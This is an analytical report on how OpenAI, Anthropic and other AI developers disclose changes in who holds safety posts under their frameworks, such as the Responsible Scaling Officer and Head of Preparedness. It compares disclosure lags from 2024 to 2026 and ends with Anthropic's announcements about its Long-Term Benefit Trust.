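# Public disclosure and outside tracking of changes in who holds AI safety roles

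## Which safety posts do AI developers have, and do their published frameworks say who holds them?

A safety framework is a document describing how an AI developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as help with making biological weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published on GovAI's research blog, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar.

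Frameworks of this kind need people to judge whether a test result is alarming, approve or block a release, and hear from staff who think the company has broken its own rules. A safety role-holder is someone who holds a post with stated duties under a framework or leads the team that carries the framework out. When role-holders resign or change jobs, the public may not learn of it.

Anthropic's framework shows most clearly how much such a person decides. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, dated 8 July 2026, the company has a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member responsible for putting the policy into practice. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which covers the dangers its models pose, the measures it has taken against them and its reasons for going ahead. In-house experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it,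 and the chief executive and the RSO give final approval. These two also decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the development or release plans that depend on it can proceed. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already create.

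Between reports, the RSO approves relevant development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and checks that the work has enough resources. The RSO also proposes amendments to the policy and decides what its unclear passages mean. Staff can raise a suspected breach with the RSO, but they must also be able to raise it with an executive who does not report to the RSO. A complaint about the RSO's conduct must reach at least one board member.

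That is a lot of authority for one employee, and outsiders have reasons to want the employee's name. The RSO and the chief executive both approve a release, but only the chief executive is a public figure by virtue of the job. If the release goes badly, outsiders need the RSO's name to know who else approved it. They also need it to judge conflicts of interest. Anthropic requires the outside experts who review its Risk Reports to have no financial interest in the company and no family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there. The policy sets no such conditions for the RSO, and they would make little sense for a salaried employee. But an RSO might also run a research group whose models are up for approval, or hold a large block of shares, and nobody outside can weigh that without knowing who the person is.

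The policy requires both the chief executive and the RSO to approve a Risk Report, but it does not provide for a deputy or acting RSO. If the RSO post is vacant, either the reports stop or someone approves them under authority the policy does not describe.

### Replacement, vacancy and abolition

In a replacement, a new person takes an existing post. OpenAI appears to have replaced its head of safety in 2026. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* that Johannes Heidecke, who held the post, had left. An OpenAI spokesperson then called Saachi Jain "our head of safety" in a statement to ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

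A post is vacant when it still exists but nobody holds it. If Anthropic's RSO resigned and the company took two months to find a successor, the post would be vacant for those two months, even if the chief executive arranged informal cover.

In an abolition, the developer ends the post and divides its duties among other people. OpenAI may have done this with its Head of Preparedness, who led the team that assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, but the facts are disputed. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved the team the month before and distributed its work among other groups, including those for cybersecurity and biosecurity. Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026) adds that Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team, stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI systems that can improve themselves.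 OpenAI told ETV Bharat that it had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. Constantin (2026) updated her article, *OpenAI preparedness team*, to include OpenAI's denial. The statement quoted by ETV Bharat does not make clear whether OpenAI still has a Head of Preparedness.

So the three changes can be hard to tell apart from outside. A post that stays empty for long enough has effectively gone, and a company may say it reorganised a post that critics say it abolished.

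### What the Anthropic and OpenAI texts contain

Anthropic concentrates the work in one officer, while the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides it among more people. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence for each release within the framework's scope and recommends what to do. Its members serve renewable one-year terms, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or anyone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can also decide without consulting the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this process and can ask for reports and review decisions, which the board itself may reverse.

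The appendix that allocates these powers contains no personal names. The people who hold them are also harder to track than a single officer would be. Members of the group serve one-year terms, so its entire membership could have changed since April 2025 without any change to the text. The chief executive is the only publicly known person in the chain but can delegate the final decision, so a reader cannot assume that the chief executive makes it.

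The same appendix assigns no role to a Head of Preparedness. That post does appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and that the newer document applied parts of it to particular regulatory obligations. The newer document mentions the Head of Preparedness once, in a list of those who may propose updates to it, along with the Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Safety Systems, the Chief Information Security Officer and the General Counsel. Its section on responsibility for managing risk assigns that responsibility to corporate entities, OpenAI OpCo LLC for the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU, and refers to the older framework's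 appendix for detail.

A smaller problem is that OpenAI's titles vary. Its 2025 framework refers to a "safety organization leader", its 2026 document to a Head of Safety Systems, and its spokesperson in August 2026 to a head of safety. These are probably one job, but none of the texts connects the titles, so a reader who learns that Jain is head of safety still has to guess which of the written duties are hers.

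The table compares these three texts. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft also have frameworks, but the table doesn't show what those contain.

| | Anthropic, RSP v3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office or committee in the text | RSO, with the chief executive, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety Advisory Group and its chair, chief executive or designee, board committee | Head of Preparedness, Head of Safety Systems and others who may propose updates; board bodies that oversee them |
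| Name of the holder | No | No, in the sections on governance and decisions | No |
| Promise of notice when the holder changes | No | No, in the same sections | No |
| Change log | Yes, for every version | Yes, as an appendix listing the key changes | Yes, for material updates, within 30 days of the update |

OpenAI's older framework may soon change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a rewrite was under way, after the company's models had begun to approach or cross thresholds first outlined in that document. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* dates the company's statement to 18 August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post about a model with advanced hacking abilities, still linked to the April 2025 edition as the framework in force.

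In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, OpenAI describes new internal procedures and says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the April 2025 framework, the group reviews the reports for every release in scope. The difference could be due to casual drafting, but if it isn't, the group has lost some of its role without an amendment to the framework that defines that role.

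Developers have ordinary reasons to name the office but not its holder in a policy. Names go out of date, and some holders may not want the attention. At Anthropic, the board must also approve any change to the RSP, so if the RSP named the holder, each new appointment would require an amendment. A developer could still list the current holder on a web page.

Anthropic could announce a new Responsible Scaling Officer on the updates page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it undertakes to "inform the public of any developments" in the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It has used the page for more than new versions of the policy. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days late, and in March 2026 it posted a revised procedure for staff who report breaches. The entries run to May 2026, and none of them identifies the officer. Read generously, "any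 developments" already covers an appointment, but the phrase is too vague to hold Anthropic to giving notice of one.

Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet its statutory obligations. Information missing from the RSP could appear there.

### Why comparing versions misses a replacement

The usual way to check whether a developer has changed its framework is to save each version and compare it with the next. Anthropic makes this fairly easy. The log at the back of the RSP has nine entries from September 2023 to July 2026, five of them from 2026, and the company records even corrected typos. For several versions it also publishes a redline, a marked-up copy showing every difference from the previous text.

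Anthropic's policy refers to the RSO as a designated member of staff. That description stays accurate when one person replaces another, so Anthropic has no reason to correct it. Anthropic promises to publish amended versions of the policy by the day they take effect and to log the differences, but a change of RSO doesn't require an amendment. An outsider who compared copies of the policy from before and after the change would therefore find them identical.

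Anthropic appointed a new Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. The log's entry for October of that year records an expansion of the officer's duties but doesn't mention the new appointment.

Comparing versions of a framework also won't reveal a vacancy, even though a vacancy may put the company in breach. Anthropic commits to "maintain the position of RSO", and it is debatable how long the post can stay empty before the company has broken that commitment, but a breach would not change the policy's text. The annual outside review of Anthropic's compliance with its main procedural commitments might pick up a long vacancy, but the policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing that review.

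The abolition of a post should be easier to detect. If Anthropic abolished the post of RSO, the policy's passages on approving Risk Reports, receiving complaints and amending the policy itself would become false. The company would have to rewrite them, get the board's approval and publish the new version, and comparing it with the old one would reveal the change. This assumes that the company amends the policy before abolishing the post or promptly afterwards.

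OpenAI gives itself more leeway on this point. Its Frontier Governance Framework allows 30 days to publish a material update with a justification, counted from when the document is updated rather than from the event that made the update necessary. The company's legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are required. If OpenAI abolished the post of Head of Preparedness but left the title in the list, the 30 days would never begin. The company might eventually notice the outdated title in the annual assessment it has committed to.

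ConductAtlas (2026), a service that stores copies of web pages and compares them automatically, checked the page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework on 21 July and 11 August 2026. Infobae dates the reported break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team to the end of July, between those two checks. The comparison found no sentences added or removed and only one modified, where a featured article about cyber defence had replaced an older one. A later comparison, covering 7 to 9 September, found only changes to layout and links. This is weak evidence about the framework itself, because ConductAtlas compared the web page and not the PDF that holds the full text, and because OpenAI denies that the break-up took place. It does show that this kind of monitor can return only a low-severity alert about a featured article while the leadership of a safety team is in question.

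If a framework included one line giving the RSO's name and date of appointment, that line would become false when the RSO was replaced. The company would then have to edit it, and every tool that compares versions of the framework would flag the edit.

### Could a Risk Report disclose a new officer?

The RSP's governance section does not promise notice of a change of RSO, but another part of the policy might require it. When a Risk Report describes Anthropic's current measures against a risk, the company must either keep to that description or report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. Each report must also review noteworthy departures from the "risk mitigation practices" in the previous one and discuss what they mean for the overall level of risk. Whether these rules cover a change of RSO depends on whether the RSO's identity or presence counts as such a practice.

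The list of contents in Anthropic's policy suggests that appointing a new Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) does not in itself change a risk mitigation. Under risk mitigations, Anthropic undertakes to describe what it has implemented for each model in "security, deployment safeguards, and alignment domains". These measures include access controls on a model's files, filters that block dangerous requests, and training against deceptive behaviour. The RSO, who signs off on them, is covered in a separate section on governance, which has its own commitments.

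On a wider reading, review by a responsible officer is itself a protection, and a Risk Report could describe it as one. Risk Reports must also cover any other considerations "material to our risk analysis", and a change in who judges that analysis might qualify. If a report had stated that the RSO approves each major release, and releases then continued while the post was vacant, Anthropic would have departed from a practice it had described, and it would be hard to argue that the departure was not noteworthy.

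The duty probably covers a long vacancy but probably not an ordinary replacement, even on the wider reading. When one RSO succeeds another, the practice described in the report (an RSO approves releases) continues and only the person changes. A change of officer would be reportable only if Anthropic regarded the officer's personal judgement as part of the mitigation. Anthropic could take that view, but the choice is its own, since it also decides what is noteworthy. Williams and Freund complain more broadly that the new transparency measures still rely largely on self-reporting.

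Where the duty does apply, disclosure could take months. A Risk Report describes the company's position on a coverage date, which may fall up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come up to six months after publication. If a report with a coverage date of 1 January appears on 31 January, and the RSO leaves on 2 January, Anthropic may include the departure in that report but does not have to. The next report is due by the end of July, almost seven months after the departure. The policy can require a faster, separate update for a new and more dangerous model, but not for a change of staff.

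## How did changes in OpenAI's safety leadership become public?

OpenAI's frameworks don't name the people who hold its safety posts, so the public has had to learn of changes from journalists, departing staff and, occasionally, the chief executive, Sam Altman. The post with the longest record, Head of Preparedness, has had at least three holders since 2023. It was vacant for about ten months in 2025 and early 2026, and it is unclear whether it still exists.

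### The Head of Preparedness, 2023 to 2026

Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. The Information was the first to report the move, the week after OpenAI told its staff. OpenAI told employees that he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", but a person who had seen the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent than the old one.

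Altman also confirmed the move on X, about a week after staff had heard and after the news was out. According to Reuters' *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*, he called Mądry's new project very important and said that two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, would take over the team in the meantime.

Weng left the company that November. Candela gave up the post around late March 2025, and about three weeks later he wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. The newsletter Obsolete reported this the next day in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In the article, an OpenAI spokesperson said that Candela was working on areas he was "really excited about", that several teams now shared the preparedness work, and that OpenAI had put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group.

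In response to a journalist's question about somebody else, the spokesperson also disclosed that Sandhini Agarwal chaired that group and had led its work for two months. This was one of the more powerful safety positions in the company. OpenAI published the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework the same day, shortly after Obsolete contacted the company.

The spokesperson's account sounds as if OpenAI had abolished the post of Head of Preparedness and divided its duties among teams. But in late December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), Candela, who had since moved to run recruiting, had left the role without a dedicated permanent head. Altman promoted the vacancy on social media, writing that models were "starting to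 present some real challenges" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

Either the post had been vacant since March, or OpenAI had abolished it and later decided to restore it. Outsiders would have struggled to tell which before the advertisement appeared, about nine months after Candela left.

OpenAI filled the role much more publicly, with little or no delay in disclosure. On 3 February 2026, Altman announced on X that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes Altman calling him "by far the best candidate". Scandinaro also posted about the risks he would be working on.

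Scandinaro led OpenAI's Preparedness team for about five months. In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. The dispute has obscured the fact that Scandinaro no longer runs the team. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), a corrected version of an article that had first repeated the Financial Times story, adds that Engadget "understands" this to be the only change to the team. Engadget doesn't give a source for that, and the spokesperson's quoted statement doesn't mention Scandinaro.

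The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) also carries the denial. It notes that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and that nobody disputes the division of the work by subject among senior staff. (An entry in a public incident database, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), records the disbanding as fact.)

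If the Financial Times has the date right, the lag was about two weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, which covered an earlier reshuffle in July, gives the date some indirect support because it said the company still had a Head of Preparedness. That statement would have become outdated about three weeks later.

Mądry left OpenAI in May 2026 and announced on X in October that he was returning to work on safety with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki and Altman welcomed him in their own posts, and Altman wrote that Mądry had agreed to take charge of the matter at the company's request. But Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) notes that neither Mądry nor Pachocki gave Mądry's formal position, and that OpenAI itself issued no statement. He may have his old post, a new one, or no post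 with stated duties under the framework.

### Teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI has also closed several safety teams, and each closure eliminated a leader's post. The Superalignment team worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Wired reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike then wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*, a Verge report copied by techyes.

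Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024, and other departments absorbed his team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* recounts that Brundage published his reasons on Substack. One reason, according to Obsolete, was that OpenAI constrained what he could publish. The person who ran a closed team can give a franker account of the closure than a company would, but only if they are willing to write one.

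The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team in February 2026 became public through the newsletter Platformer and a blog post by the team's leader, Josh Achiam. In the post, Achiam described his new job as OpenAI's "chief futurist". OpenAI described the team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, according to Data Phoenix. A spokesperson attributed the closure to the routine reorganisations of a fast-moving company, and said the six or seven members were doing similar work elsewhere but couldn't say exactly where. Achiam resigned in July, four days before Gizmodo covered the departure of the head of safety systems.

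Two other departures are less directly relevant, because neither person is known to have had stated duties under the framework. According to Calcalist, Chloé Bakalar became head of ethics in August 2025, and the Financial Times reported her exit a year later. David Robinson, who worked on the safety reports that accompany major launches, announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026.

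### Who runs Safety Systems now?

Johannes Heidecke took over OpenAI's Safety Systems from Weng in 2024. The December 2025 job listing placed the Head of Preparedness in this part of the company. On 10 July 2026, Wired reported that Heidecke had told staff he was leaving. Wired had also seen a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the new arrangement. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who would take a new role as vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent one.

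The public learned of this within days of OpenAI's staff, and may have learned before Heidecke left. The only source for his last day is a newsletter, aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, which puts it at the end of July. If that date is right, Heidecke and Scandinaro gave up their posts at about the same time, and the press learned of one change weeks before the other.

Chen gave OpenAI's explanation. He wrote in a memo that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reproduces his statement to Wired that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

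Jain probably holds the post now, but her exact title is unclear. In July she was the interim head. In August the spokesperson who denied the break-up of the Preparedness team called her "our head of safety", without the word "interim". OpenAI may have ended its search and given her the job, or the spokesperson may just have been using a shorter title. The difference matters somewhat because an interim head may have less standing to delay a launch than one who expects to stay.

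It is even harder to tell who chairs the Safety Advisory Group. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* mentions that Agarwal left the company in July 2026. It describes her as a former leader of safety teams but doesn't say whether she still chaired the group. OpenAI's November 2026 account of how it manages risk again refers to review by the group without naming a chair.

### How long the changes took to surface

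The table lists twelve changes in order. "Became public" means the earliest disclosure in the accounts above. The lag is the time from the change to that disclosure, or from the notice to staff where the date of the change is unclear.

| Change | Took effect | Became public | Channel | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment closed (abolition) | May 2024 | May 2024 | Wired | Unclear, probably days |
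| Mądry moved, Candela and Weng take over (replacement) | July 2024 | July 2024 | The Information, with Altman on X | About a week |
| Brundage resigns, AGI Readiness closed (abolition) | October 2024 | October 2024 | Brundage's Substack post | Unclear, probably short |
| Agarwal leads the Safety Advisory Group (appointment) | About February 2025 | April 2025 | Spokesperson's reply to Obsolete | About two months |
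| Candela leaves Preparedness (vacancy) | Late March 2025 | April 2025 | Candela's LinkedIn post | About three weeks |
| OpenAI confirms that the post is open (same vacancy) | Late March 2025 | Late December 2025 | Job listing, Altman on X | About nine months |
| Scandinaro appointed (end of the vacancy) | February 2026 | 3 February 2026 | Altman on X | None |
| Mission Alignment closed (abolition) | By February 2026 | February 2026 | Platformer, Achiam's blog post | Unknown |
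| Heidecke leaves, Jain steps in (replacement, interim) | July 2026 | 10 July 2026 | Wired, from a staff memo | Days |
| Scandinaro leaves Preparedness (vacancy or abolition) | End of July 2026, per the Financial Times | Mid-August 2026 | Financial Times | About two weeks |
| Bakalar leaves (no successor known) | Unknown | August 2026 | Financial Times | Unknown |
| Mądry returns (appointment, post unknown) | October 2026 | October 2026 | Mądry, Pachocki and Altman on X | None known |

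Most of these lags are only a week or two, so someone who read the technology press every day would have learned of most of the changes reasonably soon.

The table includes only changes that became public. Agarwal's appointment is there because a reporter asked a question, and Candela's exit is there because he chose to write about being an intern. If a member of the Safety Advisory Group stepped down in 2025 and told nobody outside, that case is missing from the table and its lag is still growing. The true average lag is therefore probably longer than these figures suggest, but we can't tell by how much.

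### Does OpenAI announce arrivals and leave departures to others?

On all eight occasions in the table when somebody left a post or OpenAI closed a team, the news first came from the press or the person leaving, not from an OpenAI announcement. For departures, vacancies and abolitions, this supports the suspicion that the company announces good news, such as a hire, and lets bad news leak.

OpenAI did disclose the 2025 vacancy itself, but only when it needed applicants and advertised the job. By then it had spent most of a year without a permanent Head of Preparedness. If it had filled the post through a private search or from within, it might never have told the public that the post was open between Candela and his successor.

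A better counterexample came in September 2024, when OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a board member, would chair the board's Safety and Security Committee and that Altman, the company's chief executive, was no longer on it. A spokesperson later declined to tell Obsolete why he had left. OpenAI had publicly named the committee's members when it created the committee that May, so the list would have been out of date if the company hadn't announced his departure. That probably made disclosure more likely, which is a reason to publish such lists.

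The evidence gives less support to the other half of the suspicion, that OpenAI announces appointments. The table contains five appointments, including those that came with a departure. Altman announced Scandinaro's, and he, Pachocki and Mądry all publicised Mądry's return. But Altman named Candela and Weng only after the news of Mądry's removal was out. Agarwal's role became public two months late, in answer to a question, and Jain's interim appointment became known through a memo that Wired had seen.

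The two groups differ in where the person came from. Scandinaro came from Anthropic and Mądry returned after a few months away, while Candela, Weng, Agarwal and Jain already worked at OpenAI. Five cases are not many, but the pattern makes sense. A prominent hire from a rival is good publicity and would be hard to keep quiet anyway. An internal move needs only a note to staff, and the company doesn't have to announce it publicly.

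This would make these posts harder to track, since companies often promote from within when they need someone to run an existing safety team at short notice.

An early example comes from before the Preparedness team had any record. Dave Willner, the head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023. That December, The Information reported that OpenAI had given up looking for a successor and was replacing his division with three teams, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which was also copied from The Verge. The abandoned search became public through the press, while the company's blog post described what the new teams would do.

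### The revenue chief got a blog post

Comparing how OpenAI handles changes in safety leadership and in other senior jobs is a fair test of whether it is secretive about safety in particular.

In August 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, left after less than a year. Greg Brockman, the company's president, published a blog post about it. Axios reports that the post thanked Dresser for leading the revenue organisation "through a formative period" and explained what her successor, Dali Rajic, would bring to the job. Anyone could read about the change and OpenAI's reasons for it on the company's own website.

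The Preparedness story broke at almost the same time. The public information about that change was a newspaper report, OpenAI's denial, and what Engadget said it understood about Scandinaro, without naming a source. Although the denial disputed a different point, it named Jain as the executive in charge of OpenAI's preparedness work, which assesses catastrophic risks. The Next Web notes that OpenAI had not previously named Jain in that role.

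The contrast doesn't prove that OpenAI treats safety posts worse than others. In April 2026 Fidji Simo, Altman's second-in-command, took several weeks of medical leave, and other executives took over her duties. The Information reported this first, and Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) confirmed it from an internal memo. Simo was far more senior than any Head of Preparedness, yet her absence also became public through a leak. Medical leave is sensitive, though, and a company has good reason not to publicise it.

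Rajic also came from another company, the cybersecurity firm Wiz, so his case fits the idea that OpenAI announces people it recruits from outside. Customers and investors also have an obvious interest in who runs sales before a stock-market listing. The comparison does show that announcing a change takes very little effort. For Mądry's move, Heidecke's exit and Simo's leave, OpenAI had already written or delivered an announcement to its staff. To make a public version, it would have needed to write a few sentences and perhaps remove some internal detail.

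### Work spread across teams

OpenAI's explanations mostly describe the new arrangement as an improvement, saying that the people who moved had important or exciting work to do and that their old duties were in good hands. Some of this is surely true. Mądry did go on to work on reasoning, and Candela had spent 16 years in management and wanted to write code again. But the company has been much less forthcoming about who holds these posts now than about why people left them.

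After Candela left in April 2025, OpenAI explained that several teams shared the preparedness work, and it gave a version of the same explanation in August 2026, after Scandinaro left. In between, it advertised for one person to lead the framework's "technical strategy and execution", with duties that included developing threat models, testing for dangerous capabilities and setting risk thresholds. These duties overlap heavily with the work that the spokesperson had assigned to several teams eight months earlier. OpenAI may have found that the shared arrangement needed someone in charge, or more capable models may have made the job bigger, as Altman implied in his post. Either would be a reasonable basis for a change of mind, and knowing which it was would be useful now that the company has gone back to dividing the work.

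The Next Web gives the case for dividing a central safety team. Warnings can pile up in such a team without anyone acting on them, whereas specialists who sit with the engineers can catch problems earlier. That may well be right, and the company could still tell the public who the specialists are.

The division makes leadership changes harder for outsiders to track. When there was a single Head of Preparedness, they had one title to search for, and a journalist who saw "former" in front of it on Candela's profile knew there was news to report. OpenAI's August statement refers instead to several "strong research leaders" and names none of them. If the leader for biological risks changes teams, a reporter who learns of the move will first have to establish that this person held the job.

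## How have Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI handled such changes?

In October 2024 Anthropic named both the old and the new holder of a safety post on its own website, which OpenAI has seldom done. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, would succeed Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and the chief technology officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The news is easy to miss because it comes near the end of a blog post, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in a paragraph that begins with "Additionally".

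Anthropic said that McCandlish had been Responsible Scaling Officer for the previous year, had overseen the first implementation of its Responsible Scaling Policy and would stay on as chief technology officer. It also advertised a new post, Head of Responsible Scaling, to coordinate the many teams that the policy relies on.

Anthropic didn't say who chose Kaplan, why the role was changing hands or on what day he would start. It wrote in its post that Kaplan "will serve", which suggests that the public was told at or before the handover. If so, there was no disclosure lag, but outsiders can't confirm that without a start date.

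OpenAI publicised people it hired from outside, while its internal promotions and moves mostly became known through leaks or a spokesperson's answers. Kaplan's case goes against that pattern because he already worked at Anthropic, but it is only one case, and Anthropic was publishing a long post about the policy that day anyway.

With the names, outsiders could see that both officers had another senior technical job. Readers could now take into account that a chief science officer presumably cares a good deal about the research whose risks he has to judge. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critical essay posted soon afterwards on the forum LessWrong, argues that the first policy at least tied safeguards to the results of tests specified in advance, although Anthropic could decide afterwards that a test had been too cautious. Under the 2024 version, it says, staff design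 the tests as they go and the outcome depends on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan". Amodei is the chief executive. Whether or not that is a fair reading of the policy, the essay could name Kaplan only because Anthropic had disclosed his role.

### Who is Anthropic's officer now?

Kaplan may well still be the RSO, but we can't confirm it, because in July 2026 neither the policy nor its updates page named the holder. Anthropic announced Kaplan's appointment in a news post on 15 October 2024. The updates page has a long entry for that day, covering planned safeguards and lessons from the policy's first year, but it doesn't mention the change of officer.

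The policy doesn't require Risk Reports to name the RSO, though they would be a natural place to do so because the RSO has to approve each one. It also lets Anthropic redact published reports to protect "the personal privacy of individuals", but the company must disclose that each redaction exists and aim to give a brief reason for it.

Privacy would be a weak reason for withholding the RSO's name, because Anthropic has published it once. The officer's identity can hardly be a secret inside the company either, since Anthropic promises to share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees and staff can take suspected breaches to the RSO.

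Anthropic's public documents would look the same whether Kaplan has held the post since 2024 or handed it to someone else last spring. If he has held it throughout, the company has had no replacement to announce, so none of this shows that it has hidden a change.

The Head of Responsible Scaling role is even harder to track. Anthropic advertised the job in 2024, but the governance section of the 2026 policy doesn't mention it. The company may have filled the post, renamed it or dropped it, and advertising the job doesn't oblige it to disclose which.

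The policy also depends on people well below the RSO. In the 2024 post, Anthropic listed five groups that helped manage risk under it. They included the Frontier Red Team, which works out how models might cause harm and tests for dangerous abilities, and a team responsible for drafting the policy and checking that the company follows it. Anthropic named none of the groups' leaders, so if one had left soon afterward, outsiders would have had no earlier name to compare with.

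### Mrinank Sharma's letter

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with plans to study poetry and published a letter about his resignation on X. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes the letter as two pages long, with footnotes. In it, Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most.

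Sharma may not have held a safety role in the same sense as the RSO. The policy assigns no duties to his post, though his team worked on the kind of safeguards the policy depends on. Either way, the public learned of his departure because he chose to write about it.

A personal letter can explain a departure better than most company announcements do, but it is a poor way to learn what happens to the job. Tech Brew doesn't mention a successor or quote any statement from Anthropic about the team, so it is unclear whether Anthropic filled the role, left it vacant or abolished it. Anthropic may have decided this internally the same day.

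The current RSP gives people in Sharma's position some protection. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising a company, in ways that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Anyone who signs such an agreement must be free to reveal that the clause exists. These terms make it easier to speak out when leaving, but they do nothing to make quiet departures public, and most people who change jobs don't publish a letter.

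An example from the same week shows what can happen without one. According to Tech Brew, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive in early January, more than a month earlier.

### How Anthropic announces new trustees

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that helps oversee Anthropic, has a much fuller public record. Its members count as safety role-holders because the RSP gives them duties. They must approve the outside experts who review a Risk Report, and they can ask for a review themselves. They also elect some of the directors who approve changes to the RSP.

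Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which introduced the trust, names all five founding trustees and gives their outside jobs. It also says that Anthropic's board chose them after a year-long search, that they would serve one-year terms, and that the trustees would elect their own successors. No developer framework discussed so far gives nearly this much detail about its safety officers.

Anthropic has continued to name new members as they join. It announced the appointment of Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and made three more announcements in 2026.

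On 21 January Anthropic (2026) introduced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, as a trustee and said that two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had finished their terms. In July it added Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, to the Trust. The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) dates that announcement to the 9th. On 4 August Anthropic announced that Cuéllar had left the Trust to become its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and government relations.

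| Change in the Trust | Became public | Disclosure lag | Not in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahl and Robinson leave | 21 January 2026 | Unknown | The day their terms ended |
| Cuéllar joins | 21 January 2026 | Probably none | The day his term began |
| Bernanke joins | 9 July 2026 | Probably none | The day his term began |
| Cuéllar leaves (vacancy) | 4 August 2026 | At most 26 days | The day he stepped down, and a date for choosing a successor |

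The 26-day limit comes from the Bernanke post, in which Anthropic listed Neil Buddy Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar as the trustees he was joining. Cuéllar was therefore still a trustee on 9 July, and he can't have left more than 26 days before the public heard. The January post has no such list, and no earlier list is available to show when Bahl and Robinson stopped serving. A dated list of current members takes one sentence and lets outsiders check the lag even when the company doesn't give the date of a change.

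Cuéllar's exit is also the clearest case of a company announcing a vacancy when it arose. Anthropic wrote that he had stepped down and that the Trust would choose a successor "under its normal process". OpenAI, by comparison, took about nine months to confirm publicly that it had an opening for a Head of Preparedness.

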